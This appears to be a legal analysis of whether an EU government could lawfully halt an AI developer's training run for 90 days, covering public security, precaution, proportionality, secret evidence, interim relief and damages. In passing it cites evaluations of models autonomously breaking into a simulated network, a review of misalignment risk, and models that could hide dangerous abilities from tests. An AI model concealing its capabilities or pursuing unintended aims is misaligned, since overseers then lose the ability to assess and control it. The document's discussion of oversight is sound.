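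The company's case would be strongest if the minister let the training run finish and then banned the model's release. The Act harmonises the rules for placing general-purpose models on the market, and the Commission has the power to restrict their release. The government would then depend almost entirely on the competences clause in Article 2(3). It could argue that a state facing a grave threat cannot be expected to wait for the Commission, and the Court might accept this if the Commission had done nothing. Otherwise the government would have to ask the Commission to use Article 93, and the Act sets no deadline for a reply.

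## What must a government show for the order to survive in court?

If the company can rely on the freedom to provide services, the minister has to defend the 90-day order on grounds of public security. A national judge will ask whether the danger is real and serious, whether a halt is proportionate, and whether the government respected the company's Charter rights.

The judge will also have very little time. The Court of Justice usually takes well over a year to answer a preliminary reference, so the order will almost certainly expire before the Court rules. The most important decision for both sides is therefore likely to be the national court's first one, on whether to suspend the order. A company that wins later can claim damages under EU law, but only if the state's breach was sufficiently serious.

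### Which dangers count as public security?

Public security covers more than armed attack. In *Campus Oil*, a 1984 case about Irish petrol, importers had to buy up to 35% of their supplies from the state refinery at prices set by the government, usually above the market level. The Court accepted a secure fuel supply as a public security aim even though the rule looked protectionist, but it also held that economic difficulties alone cannot justify a restriction on trade.

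Governments have cited *Campus Oil* ever since, mostly without success. Greece relied on it to defend state control over the import and sale of petroleum, pointing to the country's "special geopolitical situation". In 1990 the Court agreed that a minimum supply of fuel is a matter of public security, but ruled against Greece because it had not shown that this supply would be in danger without state control.

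Courts now use the test from the Court of Justice of the EU's judgment in *Association Eglise de scientologie de Paris* (2000). A Scientology association and a related trust had challenged a French law that required some foreign investors to get prior authorisation. The Court held that a state may rely on public security only against "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society". Each state decides what its security requires, subject to some control by the EU institutions, and may not use the public security exception for purely economic ends.

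That case concerned capital, but the test also applies to services. In 2004 the Court applied it to a German authority's ban on a laser game in which players pretended to kill each other (Pinsent Masons, *German law can ban laserdrome game*). Germany won because it was protecting human dignity, and the Court did not require other member states to share Germany's view of such games.

Hungary has lost twice on this test. In *Xella Magyarország*, a minister stopped a building-materials company from buying a quarry because the buyer's ownership chain ran through Bermuda. The minister saw a long-term risk to regional supplies of gravel, sand and clay. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The objective of ensuring the supply of gravel, sand and clay* (2023), a press release, supplying local builders is not a fundamental interest of society, whereas secure supplies of petroleum, telecommunications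 and energy are. (Xella was itself Hungarian, but its German and Luxembourg parent companies provided the necessary cross-border connection. An AI company with owners in other member states could make the same argument.)

The Court added that the purchase did not seem capable of causing a genuine and serious threat. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Check out my gravel pit* (2023) treats this as a side remark, since the Court had already rejected Hungary's aim. Two years later, however, Hungary lost a case on this point. During the pandemic, it had made companies notify exports of construction materials and had given the state a right to buy the goods first, saying this protected critical infrastructure. But it could not establish that the shortage was a genuine and sufficiently serious threat, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Free Movement of Goods* (2025).

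The Hungarian cases suggest that the minister will find it hardest to prove the threat, since an attack on the power grid or a deadly pathogen would clearly harm a fundamental interest. The developer could use any public remarks about helping a national competitor as evidence of an economic aim.

### How certain must the danger be?

Nobody can prove what an unfinished model will do. EU law has dealt with similar uncertainty in food safety and medicine through the precautionary principle. *The precautionary principle under EU law* explains that decision-makers should act on a risk to health or the environment while it is still uncertain, rather than wait for science to confirm it.

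The EU's lower court, now called the General Court, limited the principle in *Pfizer* (2002) by holding that a preventive measure cannot rest on a purely hypothetical risk. There must be enough scientific evidence to make the risk plausible, though not necessarily to prove it. The case concerned an EU ban on an antibiotic that farmers used to make animals grow faster. The EU feared that resistant bacteria might pass to humans, although its scientific committee had seen no immediate risk. The judges upheld the ban, holding that the authorities may depart from expert advice if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality.

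The same limit applies to member states. Denmark used to ban the sale of foods with added vitamins unless its population needed the extra nutrients. In 2003 the Court ruled against it because the authorities had not assessed the actual risk of each product. A government that stopped every large training run because AI might be dangerous would have a similar problem.

These were health cases, and it is not clear how far the precautionary principle extends to national security. A minister who fears a pathogen can invoke the principle directly, along with the Treaty's public health exception, because a pathogen is a danger to health. For cyberattacks, the government would do better to rely on the Court's 2020 statement that a threat may be "foreseeable". Ferri (2025) argues from the case law that precaution could be key to acting early in emergencies, broadly understood, when scientific certainty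 is lacking. The proposal is reasonable, but the Court has not adopted it for security threats.

Pandemic travel bans show how much room the principle can give a government. In July 2020 Belgium briefly classified Sweden as a "red zone" and banned non-essential travel there. The travel agency Nordic Info, which had to cancel its trips, sued for compensation. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *COVID-19* (2023), the Court accepted such bans during a pandemic, as long as the rules state their reasons, are clear, non-discriminatory and proportionate, and can be challenged.

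Dąbrowska-Kłosińska, in *EU Court of Justice on Travel Bans and Border Controls*, describes the ruling as deferential to national powers. *Laws of fear in the EU* argues more broadly that precaution transforms how courts apply proportionality. If the feared harm is large enough and nobody knows how likely it is, almost any restriction can seem necessary. This is a particular problem for AI, where the harms people fear include human extinction.

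A time limit reduces the problem because the government can use a 90-day halt to replace some of its guesses with test results. If the tests reveal nothing, a second order should be harder to justify.

### What evidence could a government file?

In December 2026 a government would have better evidence on cyberattacks than a year earlier. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

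This is enough to show that AI-assisted attacks on well-protected networks are more than a hypothetical risk. It also shows that a new model can have a dangerous ability an earlier one lacked, which supports acting before a training run ends.

The developer could point out that OpenAI trained both models, so the result is weak evidence of what another company's unfinished model will be able to do. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The developer could also argue that customers can already use models with these abilities, so stopping one more adds little protection. This argument is probably the most damaging to the government, which would have to show that the new model would be more capable, easier to steal or less well guarded than those already available.

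A government worried about losing control of the model itself might turn to METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. In October 2026 METR reviewed a risk report by the American developer Anthropic. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue aims nobody intended, was low. METR's best guess was that this conclusion was right.

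The developer would quote that conclusion, because it is hard to call a threat sufficiently serious when independent experts consider the risk low. But METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. METR assessed models that existed in July, whereas the order concerns one that does not exist yet. The government can reply that the purpose of training the new model is to remove the limits on which METR relied.

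Under *Pfizer*, a minister may act despite reassuring expert advice after properly addressing it, which helps the government here. The minister cannot omit METR's conclusion from the file or treat METR's doubts as proof of danger, since experts who cannot rule out a danger have not shown that it is likely.

General reports about AI can establish that a type of danger exists, but not that a particular training run would create it. Advocate General Ćapeta would require a specific assessment of Huawei's equipment, and a court would probably expect the same for a model. The most persuasive evidence would be tests of an intermediate version of the model, saved partway through training. The developer's own forecasts of the finished model's capabilities would also help. If the developer refuses access to either, it would have little basis for objecting that the government's evidence is too general.

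### Could the company have seen the order coming?

France lost the Scientology case because its law was too vague. The law required authorisation for any investment that might threaten public policy or public security, but did not explain which investments those were. The Court of Justice of the EU held that this breached legal certainty because investors could not tell when they had to apply.

A statute that lets a minister prohibit anything "in the interests of national security" has the same weakness. The government could argue that the French law required investors to come forward themselves, whereas an AI company only has to obey an order after receiving it. That difference is real, but a developer planning an expensive training run also needs to know what might lead the state to stop it.

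A Belgian law that the Court upheld in 2002 shows what a court is likely to accept. The law gave the government a special share in the gas company Distrigaz, with the right to oppose decisions that could endanger energy supplies. The company did not need approval in advance, and the government had to object within strict time limits. It could oppose only specified types of strategic decision, and only if they threatened its energy policy. Judges could check whether the government had kept to these criteria.

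An AI statute could follow the same pattern by naming the capabilities that justify a halt, the evidence the minister needs and the longest period an order may last. Its drafters would not have to predict every danger, but they could at least distinguish a model that helps to build biological weapons from one that writes misleading advertisements.

### Would a milder measure work?

Under the proportionality test, the order must first be suitable for its aim. If the minister does nothing during a 90-day pause, the company will finish the same model three months later, and it will be no safer. The government therefore needs a plan for that time, such as testing an intermediate version, protecting the power grid against expected attacks, or making the company improve its security.

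The order must also go no further than necessary. A developer would propose several alternatives:

| Milder measure | When it would probably be enough | When it might not be |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the run and testing intermediate versions | The government does not know whether the danger exists | Tests have already found a dangerous ability |
| Monitoring the run and stopping it at an agreed warning sign | Dangerous abilities appear gradually and tests can detect them | They could appear suddenly, or the model could hide them |
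| Stronger security for the model's files | The main fear is theft | The company cannot fix the weakness while training continues |
| Limits on release | The danger comes from customers misusing the finished model | The danger arises before release |

Limits on release may be the most obvious alternative, but under the AI Act they are mainly a matter for the European Commission. A court would probably want to know whether the minister had time to ask the Commission to act, and whether the minister tried.

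A government does not have to prove that no other conceivable measure would work equally well. The Court said so in 2009, when it upheld an Italian ban on motorcycles towing trailers, which Italy defended on grounds of road safety. But the government must address the realistic alternatives. Austria lost its passport case because it did not explain why a confidential tender would not have protected the passports.

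The government's best argument for a complete halt is that it may be impossible to undo the harm later. France lost the Scientology case, but the Court accepted that authorities may need to stop a dangerous investment at the outset, because foreign capital can be hard to identify and block once it has entered a country. An AI model can be just as hard to block once someone has copied its files. This argument is strong where theft is likely or the company plans to publish the model. It is weaker if the company keeps the files secure and gives customers only online access, which it can switch off.

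A narrow order is easier to defend. In the laser game case, the authority had banned only the version in which players shot at human targets, and the Court considered that the ban went no further than necessary. Similarly, a minister could let a company continue with smaller models, keep selling existing ones and save its progress so that it can resume where it stopped.

Even a necessary order must not impose an excessive burden. A large company could survive a three-month halt, but a start-up that has borrowed heavily to pay for one training run might not. In that case the judge would weigh the start-up's closure against the danger the order is meant to prevent, and might uphold the order only if the state compensates the company.

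### One company or all of them?

An order against one company is narrower than a general rule, and it fits the individual assessment that the Court normally expects. But if a competitor in the same country is training a similar model, the government will have to explain why the minister chose to halt only this company.

Romania lost a case in 2020 partly because it had applied a rule inconsistently. It required electricity producers to sell all their available power on the national market, which prevented them from exporting it directly, and said this protected the country's supply. But traders could buy the same electricity and export it freely, so the Court found the rule disproportionate.

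A government can justify treating developers differently if their risks differ. For example, one company may have left its model files poorly protected, or be training its model on data about dangerous viruses. Foreign competitors are a harder problem because the government cannot stop them. The developer might argue that a halt is pointless if an American company will release an equally capable model next month. A state does not have to solve a problem everywhere before it can act at home, but this argument weakens its claim that the halt will reduce the danger. The argument has much less force when the danger is local, such as the theft of a model from a poorly guarded data centre.

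A rule that applies to everyone avoids the suspicion of favouritism, but it also stops training runs that threaten nobody. It can also take longer, because if it counts as a technical regulation, the government must notify the Commission and normally wait three months before adopting it, with an exception for urgent public safety cases. Hungary breached that procedure in the construction materials case by adopting its rules too early. The most defensible approach is probably a general law with clear criteria, under which the minister decides on each run separately.

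### The company's rights under the Charter

If a government defends its stop order as a permitted derogation, the Charter applies to the order, as *Pfleger* confirmed. The rule goes back to *ERT* (1991), in which Greece's state broadcaster, which held a television monopoly, sued to stop a station started by a company that the city of Thessaloniki had set up. The Court held that when a state relies on a Treaty exception to justify restricting services, judges must interpret that exception in the light of fundamental rights.

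The company's most obvious Charter right, the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16, is fairly weak. The Charter recognises it "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices", and the Court has held that public authorities may limit it in many ways in the public interest. A temporary halt that lets the company sell its existing models is unlikely to destroy the essence of that freedom. Article 16 would probably add little to the proportionality test already available to the company under the freedom to provide services.

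Article 17, which protects property, is more likely to bring the company some compensation than to defeat the order, as the Huawei cases suggest.

Article 47 of the Charter, the right to an effective remedy, is likely to matter most, because the judge will otherwise have only the minister's account. The company must be able to reach a court quickly enough for a ruling to be useful. If the order lasts 90 days, a hearing after four months is too late. The national court must also be able to suspend the order while it considers the case, although it may decide not to.

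The company also has a right to give its views, usually before the decision. The French investment law gave investors 15 days to comment before the minister could order them to abandon a transaction. If the danger is urgent, a minister could reasonably stop the training run first and hear the company within a few days. Training can resume from a saved version of the model, so acting first does less permanent damage than in many other cases.

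### Can the government keep its evidence secret?

Some of the evidence may be too sensitive to publish. A test showing that a model can disable the power grid might reveal how to do it. An intelligence report that a foreign service has entered the developer's network might expose its source.

In *ZZ*, the United Kingdom had refused re-entry to a French-Algerian citizen who had lived there for years. The Court ruled that the state must tell the person the essence of the grounds, but may withhold evidence behind them if disclosure would directly harm its security, for instance by exposing its methods of investigation.

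Hungary has tested the duty to disclose the grounds several times. In a 2022 asylum case, the Court held that a judge's access to the secret file does not make up for the applicant's inability to respond to it, as Matevžič explains. Hungary then added a public prosecutor, who could read the file and give an opinion on the danger but could not tell the foreigner anything.

*Bukla*, decided in July 2026, concerned a former professional footballer who had lived in Hungary since 2005 and had two Hungarian children. The authorities ordered him to leave and banned him from returning for ten years, based on a security agency's unexplained opinion. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *EU citizenship* (2026), a prosecutor's involvement was not enough to protect his rights. Judges must be able to draw conclusions from a refusal to disclose information, and to decide the case only on the grounds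 and evidence the authorities have communicated to them. The Court did not require judges to check whether the authorities had classified the information lawfully or to let him see it.

The Court also required access to the reasons in *Protectus*, where a company had lost its security certificate, so an AI developer could probably rely on the same principle. A company does have less at stake than the people in the other cases, who risk losing their home or family life.

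A statement that the model "could threaten national security" would not be enough for the stop order. Matevžič reports that Hungarian agencies sometimes disclosed only one sentence naming a criminal offence, which the Hungarian Helsinki Committee considers inadequate. An AI company would need to know roughly what dangerous ability the government fears, why it expects this training run to produce it, and whether the concern is misuse, theft or loss of control. Otherwise the company could not explain that it had already removed the relevant data or fixed the security flaw. The government could disclose this without describing a weakness in the power grid or naming a source.

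A government that refuses to reveal the essence of its case against a developer may have to defend the order with public evidence alone, which could be too general to succeed. In several Hungarian cases, the agencies withdrew their finding that someone was dangerous rather than disclose the reason.

### Two versions of the order

Suppose a national law applies to every developer and lists the model abilities that can justify a halt. The security agency tests an intermediate version of a company's new model and finds that it can break into control systems like those of the national grid, which the company's previous model could not do. An audit shows that outsiders could steal the model's files. The minister asks the company to pause while it fixes the problem, but the company refuses.

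The minister then stops this one run for 90 days. The company may save its progress, keep selling its existing models and resume early if it passes a new audit and the grid operator has repaired the weaknesses. The company receives a summary of the findings and can get a hearing within days before a judge, who can read the secret annex. This order would probably stand, because the evidence concerns the particular model, the delay gives the grid operator time to make repairs, and the company knows what it must do to end it. The judge might doubt that the grid needs a full 90 days of protection, but would have little reason to replace the agency's estimate with another.

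In the other version, the minister relies on a general power to act "for national security". The file contains the British test results for OpenAI's models and several articles about the dangers of AI, but nobody has examined the developer's own model or asked the developer for information. A national competitor continues with a larger training run, and the minister tells a newspaper that the country needs time to catch up. The order renews automatically, and the company receives a one-sentence explanation.

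A court would probably strike down this order, even if the model later proved to be as dangerous as the one in the first version. The government has shown that some AI models are dangerous, but not that this one would be, and the interview suggests an economic motive. The minister could repair part of the case by testing the model and issuing a new order with a fixed end date and proper reasons. The vague statute would remain a problem that only parliament could fix.

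## What happens if a government or a national court refuses to follow the Court of Justice?

A stop order binds the company as soon as it arrives, even if it breaches EU law. Under the primacy of EU law, judges must set aside a national measure that conflicts with an EU rule, but a judge has to find the conflict first. A developer that keeps training because its lawyers consider the order unlawful risks the penalties in the national statute.

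Governments usually obey when the Court of Justice rules against them, but some have refused. The EU has no police force to enforce a judgment. It can fine the state, though often only years later.

### Who can challenge the order?

The company can sue in the national courts. Its customers may be able to sue too, because the freedom to provide services also protects people who receive services from another member state. National rules determine who has a sufficient interest to sue, so a foreign client that had paid for the training run would have a better chance than one that was only waiting for the next model.

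The Commission or another member state can ask the Court of Justice directly for interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply until judgment. Such requests are rare. *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice* lists 49 infringement actions received in 2025 but only four applications for interim measures of any kind. The company can complain to the Commission but can't force it to act.

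### Can a national judge suspend it?

In 1988 the United Kingdom changed its rules on registering fishing boats to stop "quota hopping", in which boats with no real link to the country flew the British flag and used up British fishing quotas. To register, a boat now had to have British owners and managers. Factortame and other companies, most of whose directors and shareholders were Spanish, had 95 boats that did not qualify and would lose the right to fish from April 1989.

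The companies asked the English courts to suspend the new rules until the case was decided. The first court agreed, but the Court of Appeal held that judges had no power to suspend an Act of Parliament. The House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted that the companies would suffer irreparable damage. However, a common-law rule barred temporary injunctions against the government, so the Lords asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required otherwise.

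In *The Queen v Secretary of State for Transport, ex parte Factortame* (1990), the Court held that national judges must set aside a rule of national law if it is the only thing preventing them from granting interim relief. A national security statute therefore could not stop judges from suspending the minister's order if EU law governs the dispute. The Court did not specify when judges should grant such relief, and has since left the criteria to national law, as long as they do not make it practically impossible to protect EU rights.

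The House of Lords waited thirteen months for that answer. The Commission, which had sued separately, got a result in 90 days. It applied for interim measures on 4 August 1989, the Court's President granted them on 10 October, and the United Kingdom changed its rules from 2 November.

A recent French case shows how a judge may treat a short halt. During deadly riots in May 2024, the French government blocked TikTok in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific. Associations and individuals asked the Conseil d'État to suspend the block. The Conseil d'État's *TikTok in New Caledonia* explains that the urgent applications judge refused because they had not shown that the block affected them immediately and concretely. The judge also considered that the block was temporary and that other networks and the press remained available. The government lifted the block after the state of emergency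 ended on 28 May, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

The Conseil d'État annulled the TikTok block on 1 April 2025, ten months after it ended. According to the court's summary, *In exceptional circumstances, the government may temporarily suspend access*, the prime minister could block the network only for as long as it took to find and apply a milder measure, but had blocked it indefinitely. The court decided both stages of the case under French law. A developer with idle computers could show a concrete loss more easily than TikTok's users, but it would also have to answer the argument that the measure is only temporary.

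### When does the state owe damages?

Brasserie du Pêcheur, a brewery in Alsace, stopped exporting beer to Germany in 1981 because the German authorities said its beer did not comply with the national purity law. In 1987 the Court held that Germany could not apply that law to imported beer. The brewery then claimed 1.8 million Deutschmarks for lost sales, and the Court considered its claim together with one from Factortame.

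Under *Brasserie du pêcheur and Factortame* (1996), a state must compensate a claimant for breaking an EU rule if the rule was meant to give the claimant rights, the breach was sufficiently serious, and it directly caused the claimant's loss. A breach is sufficiently serious if the state "manifestly and gravely disregarded" the limits on its discretion. Judges can consider how clear the rule was and whether the state's mistake was excusable. The claimant does not have to prove any further fault, and national law may not exclude lost profits altogether.

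When the two cases returned to the national courts, the German Federal Court of Justice rejected the brewery's claim in 1996, mainly because the law on additives in beer had been unclear at the time. In 1999 the House of Lords found the British breach serious enough to justify damages, because the nationality rules were plainly discriminatory.

The first AI developer to claim damages for a halt would probably be in a position closer to the brewery's. No court has decided whether the freedom to provide services covers a training run, so a government that got this wrong could argue that its mistake was excusable. That argument would be much harder to make if the government had shown the judge no evidence or had acted to help a competitor.

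### How did the French and Belgian courts respond to the 2020 rulings?

When the data retention cases returned to Paris, the French government asked the Conseil d'État to declare that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers. Lawyers call this *ultra vires* review. Germany's Constitutional Court had made such a declaration in May 2020, in a dispute over the European Central Bank's bond purchases.

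The Conseil d'État refused on 21 April 2021. In its decision, *Conseil d'État, Assemblée, 21/04/2021, 393099, Publié au recueil Lebon* (2021), it said that French administrative judges may not deny a Luxembourg ruling its binding force on the ground that the Court has overstepped the treaties. But it reserved a different power. The constitution remains at the top of the French legal order, so a judge must set aside an EU directive or regulation, as the Court interprets it, if two conditions are met:

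- applying it would deprive a constitutional requirement of effective protection;
- EU law does not protect that requirement to an equivalent degree.

The judge may go only as far as the constitution demands, and a government that defends a national rule on this basis must give specific reasons. The Conseil d'État then held that the second condition was met for protecting the nation's fundamental interests, preventing public disorder, fighting terrorism and finding offenders. It reasoned that these matters belong wholly or mainly to the member states, quoting Article 4(2) TEU.

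The Conseil d'État applied most of the 2020 judgment. Its *Connection data* (2021) reports that the court found the threat to France serious enough to justify storing everyone's data for national security, which the Court of Justice allows, but told the government to reassess the threat regularly. It held the general storage duty unlawful for ordinary policing, except for less sensitive data such as names and IP addresses. It also gave the government six months to change the rules on intelligence services' access to data, because the independent body that reviewed requests could only advise.

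The police lost less access than this suggests, because the Conseil d'État let investigators use quick "freezing" orders to obtain data stored for national security. It considered targeted storage, the Court of Justice's alternative for fighting serious crime, neither feasible nor effective. A year later the Court of Justice rejected Denmark's argument for using data stored for national security against serious crime, so this part of the French solution is now hard to reconcile with EU law.

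Turmo, in *National Security Concerns as an Exception to EU Standards on Data Protection*, sees the Conseil d'État's 2021 decision as a new exception to the primacy of EU law and considers it "more insidious" than an open declaration that the Court exceeded its powers. Earlier French case law allowed judges to depart from EU law to protect people more than the EU did, whereas the 2021 decision would let them protect people less. The digital rights network EDRi warns in *France's highest court validates mass surveillance in the long term* that any member state can now hide behind a claim of national security. That warning goes too far, because the Conseil d'État still reviewed the claim and ruled partly against the government. Turmo objects more convincingly that a government that has lost at the Court of Justice should not get to reargue the case before its own courts.

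The Belgian Constitutional Court, which had also been reluctant, ruled one day after the French decision. According to Diritti Comparati's *The Belgian Constitutional Court's data retention judgment*, its questions to the Court of Justice amounted to an open invitation to reconsider the earlier case law. But after receiving the answer, it annulled the Belgian data storage duty without a transitional period. It did not try to save the parts on less sensitive data, because the law did not treat that data separately.

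The Belgian court does not accept primacy unconditionally either. Since 2016 it has said that transferring powers to international bodies must not undermine Belgium's national identity or the basic values of its constitution, but it did not apply that reservation here.

A French minister could try to defend a 90-day stop order with the constitutional argument. The Conseil d'État referred to directives and regulations, whereas the developer would rely on Article 56 TFEU, but the court's reasoning about the rank of the constitution would presumably apply to a Treaty article too. The argument would rarely decide the case, because EU law already permits the halt if the evidence shows that it is necessary to protect the population. The argument would matter only if the order failed the EU proportionality test and the French judges still thought that the constitution required it.

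In that event the developer could not appeal to the Court of Justice. It could ask the Commission to sue France, or it could claim damages, because a state is liable for breaches of EU law by any of its organs. However, the developer would have to bring the damages claim in the French courts, and the Court of Justice allows damages for a supreme court's mistakes only if the breach is manifest.

### What did Poland's refusal cost?

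In the Turów case, the Court ordered a company's work to stop and the government insisted that the work continue. Turów is an open-cast lignite (brown coal) mine in Poland, near the Czech and German borders. In March 2020 a Polish minister extended its permit by six years under a law that required no environmental impact assessment. The Czech Republic sued Poland on 26 February 2021 and asked the Court to halt the mining until judgment.

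The Court's Vice-President, Rosario Silva de Lapuerta, ordered the halt 84 days later. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Poland must immediately cease lignite extraction activities in the Turów mine* (2021) sets out her reasons. Mining was likely to lower the level of the groundwater that Czech communities drank, and the harm would be irreversible. Poland argued that a halt would permanently close the Turów power plant and endanger the country's energy security, but it did not substantiate the first claim, and grid operators could replace the lost electricity. The Vice-President treated the loss of jobs as financial harm, which compensation can normally repair.

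Within days, Poland said it would not comply with the order, citing energy security (Kosc, 2021, *Poland says it will not comply with EU court's order*). On 20 September the Court's Vice-President ordered Poland to pay €500,000 for each day it kept operating the mine, the first time the European Court of Justice had used a daily penalty to enforce an interim measure. Poland again vowed to keep the mine running (Foo and Koper, 2021, *Poland must pay 500,000 euros daily for ignoring EU court ruling*).

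The two governments settled on 3 February 2022. The same day, an Advocate General proposed that the Court find Poland in breach, but the settlement ended the case before the judges ruled. By then Poland owed about €68.5 million. It refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland.

Poland argued that the settlement had cancelled the debt retroactively, but it lost in the General Court in 2024 and finally in the Court of Justice on 22 January 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice dismisses Poland's appeal*, 2026). A judge may lift a daily penalty for the future but may not cancel what a state already owes. Poland's constitutional court had declared EU fines against the country unconstitutional (Notes from Poland, *EU court rejects Poland's complaint over unpaid coal mine fines*, 2024), but this had no practical effect because the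 Commission did not need a Polish court to deduct the money.

The penalty therefore worked as a fine, but it did not stop the mining. At the same rate, 90 days of refusal would cost a government €45 million, though the Court can set a higher figure. Five weeks after the Turów penalty, it ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day in a dispute over judicial discipline. Such sums would hardly deter a minister who sincerely expects a catastrophe, but they might deter one who wants to protect a national competitor.

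The reasoning in the Turów order could also help a government that halts an AI developer, because it gives irreversible harm to the public more weight than financial loss. The government would still need evidence, as the failure of Poland's energy security argument shows. The developer could be left with neither a suspension nor damages. One judge might refuse to suspend the halt because money can repair the company's loss, and another might later refuse damages because the government's mistake was excusable. A start-up that would go bankrupt during the halt has a better argument for suspension, since damages would come too late to save it.

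### Can governments change the law instead?

Governments can also resist a ruling lawfully by writing a wider security exclusion into the next EU law. Their ministers sit in the Council, which adopts most EU legislation together with the European Parliament. Mitsilegas, Guild and colleagues note in *Data retention and the future of large-scale surveillance* (2022) that several member states were resisting the Court's rulings while the EU was revising the e-Privacy Directive. The exclusion that governments wanted in that revision later reappeared in the AI Act.

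They were less successful with the European Media Freedom Act, a 2024 regulation that includes protections for journalists' sources. The Commission had proposed limits on the use of spyware against journalists. In June 2023 the governments agreed a negotiating position that added a paragraph under which those protections would not affect their responsibility for national security. Press freedom groups objected that a state could then spy on a reporter just by citing national security.

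The final text left that paragraph out and allows spyware against journalists only in investigations of serious offences, normally with prior approval from a judge or another independent authority. But a government whose intelligence service uses spyware can still argue that Article 4(2) TEU puts the operation outside EU law.

A security exclusion in a regulation also cannot take away the developer's rights under Article 56 TFEU. Governments would have to amend the treaties to do that, which requires every member state to agree to the change and ratify it.

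### Would any ruling come within 90 days?

The Court of Justice took an average of 16.7 months to complete a case in 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judicial statistics 2025*, 2026). A national judge can ask it to expedite a reference. The Court received requests or proposals for faster treatment in 88 cases that year, about a tenth of the total. But an expedited case still usually takes several months, and the faster urgent procedure is only for fields such as asylum and criminal justice.

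The Court can order interim measures sooner. In October 2018, 17 days after the Commission applied for them, the Court's Vice-President provisionally ordered Poland to suspend a law that forced Supreme Court judges to retire early. However, the Commission had started the compulsory warning stage three months before applying. If a government halted an AI developer, the Commission could skip that stage only by accusing the government of misusing the Treaty's arms or emergency clauses.

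A national judge is therefore the only one likely to rule while the halt is still in force. If that judge leaves the order in place, the company can still bring the question of whether the order was lawful to the Court of Justice after it expires, through a claim for damages. The travel agency Nordic Info did this with Belgium's pandemic travel ban of July 2020, and the Court ruled in 2023.

A judgment this late would matter most to the next developer, or to the same one if the minister renews the order. Under the *Brasserie du Pêcheur* ruling, a breach is always sufficiently serious if settled case law already makes clear that the conduct is unlawful. A government that repeated a halt the Court had found unlawful could no longer call its mistake excusable, and would owe the company compensation for any losses the company could prove.
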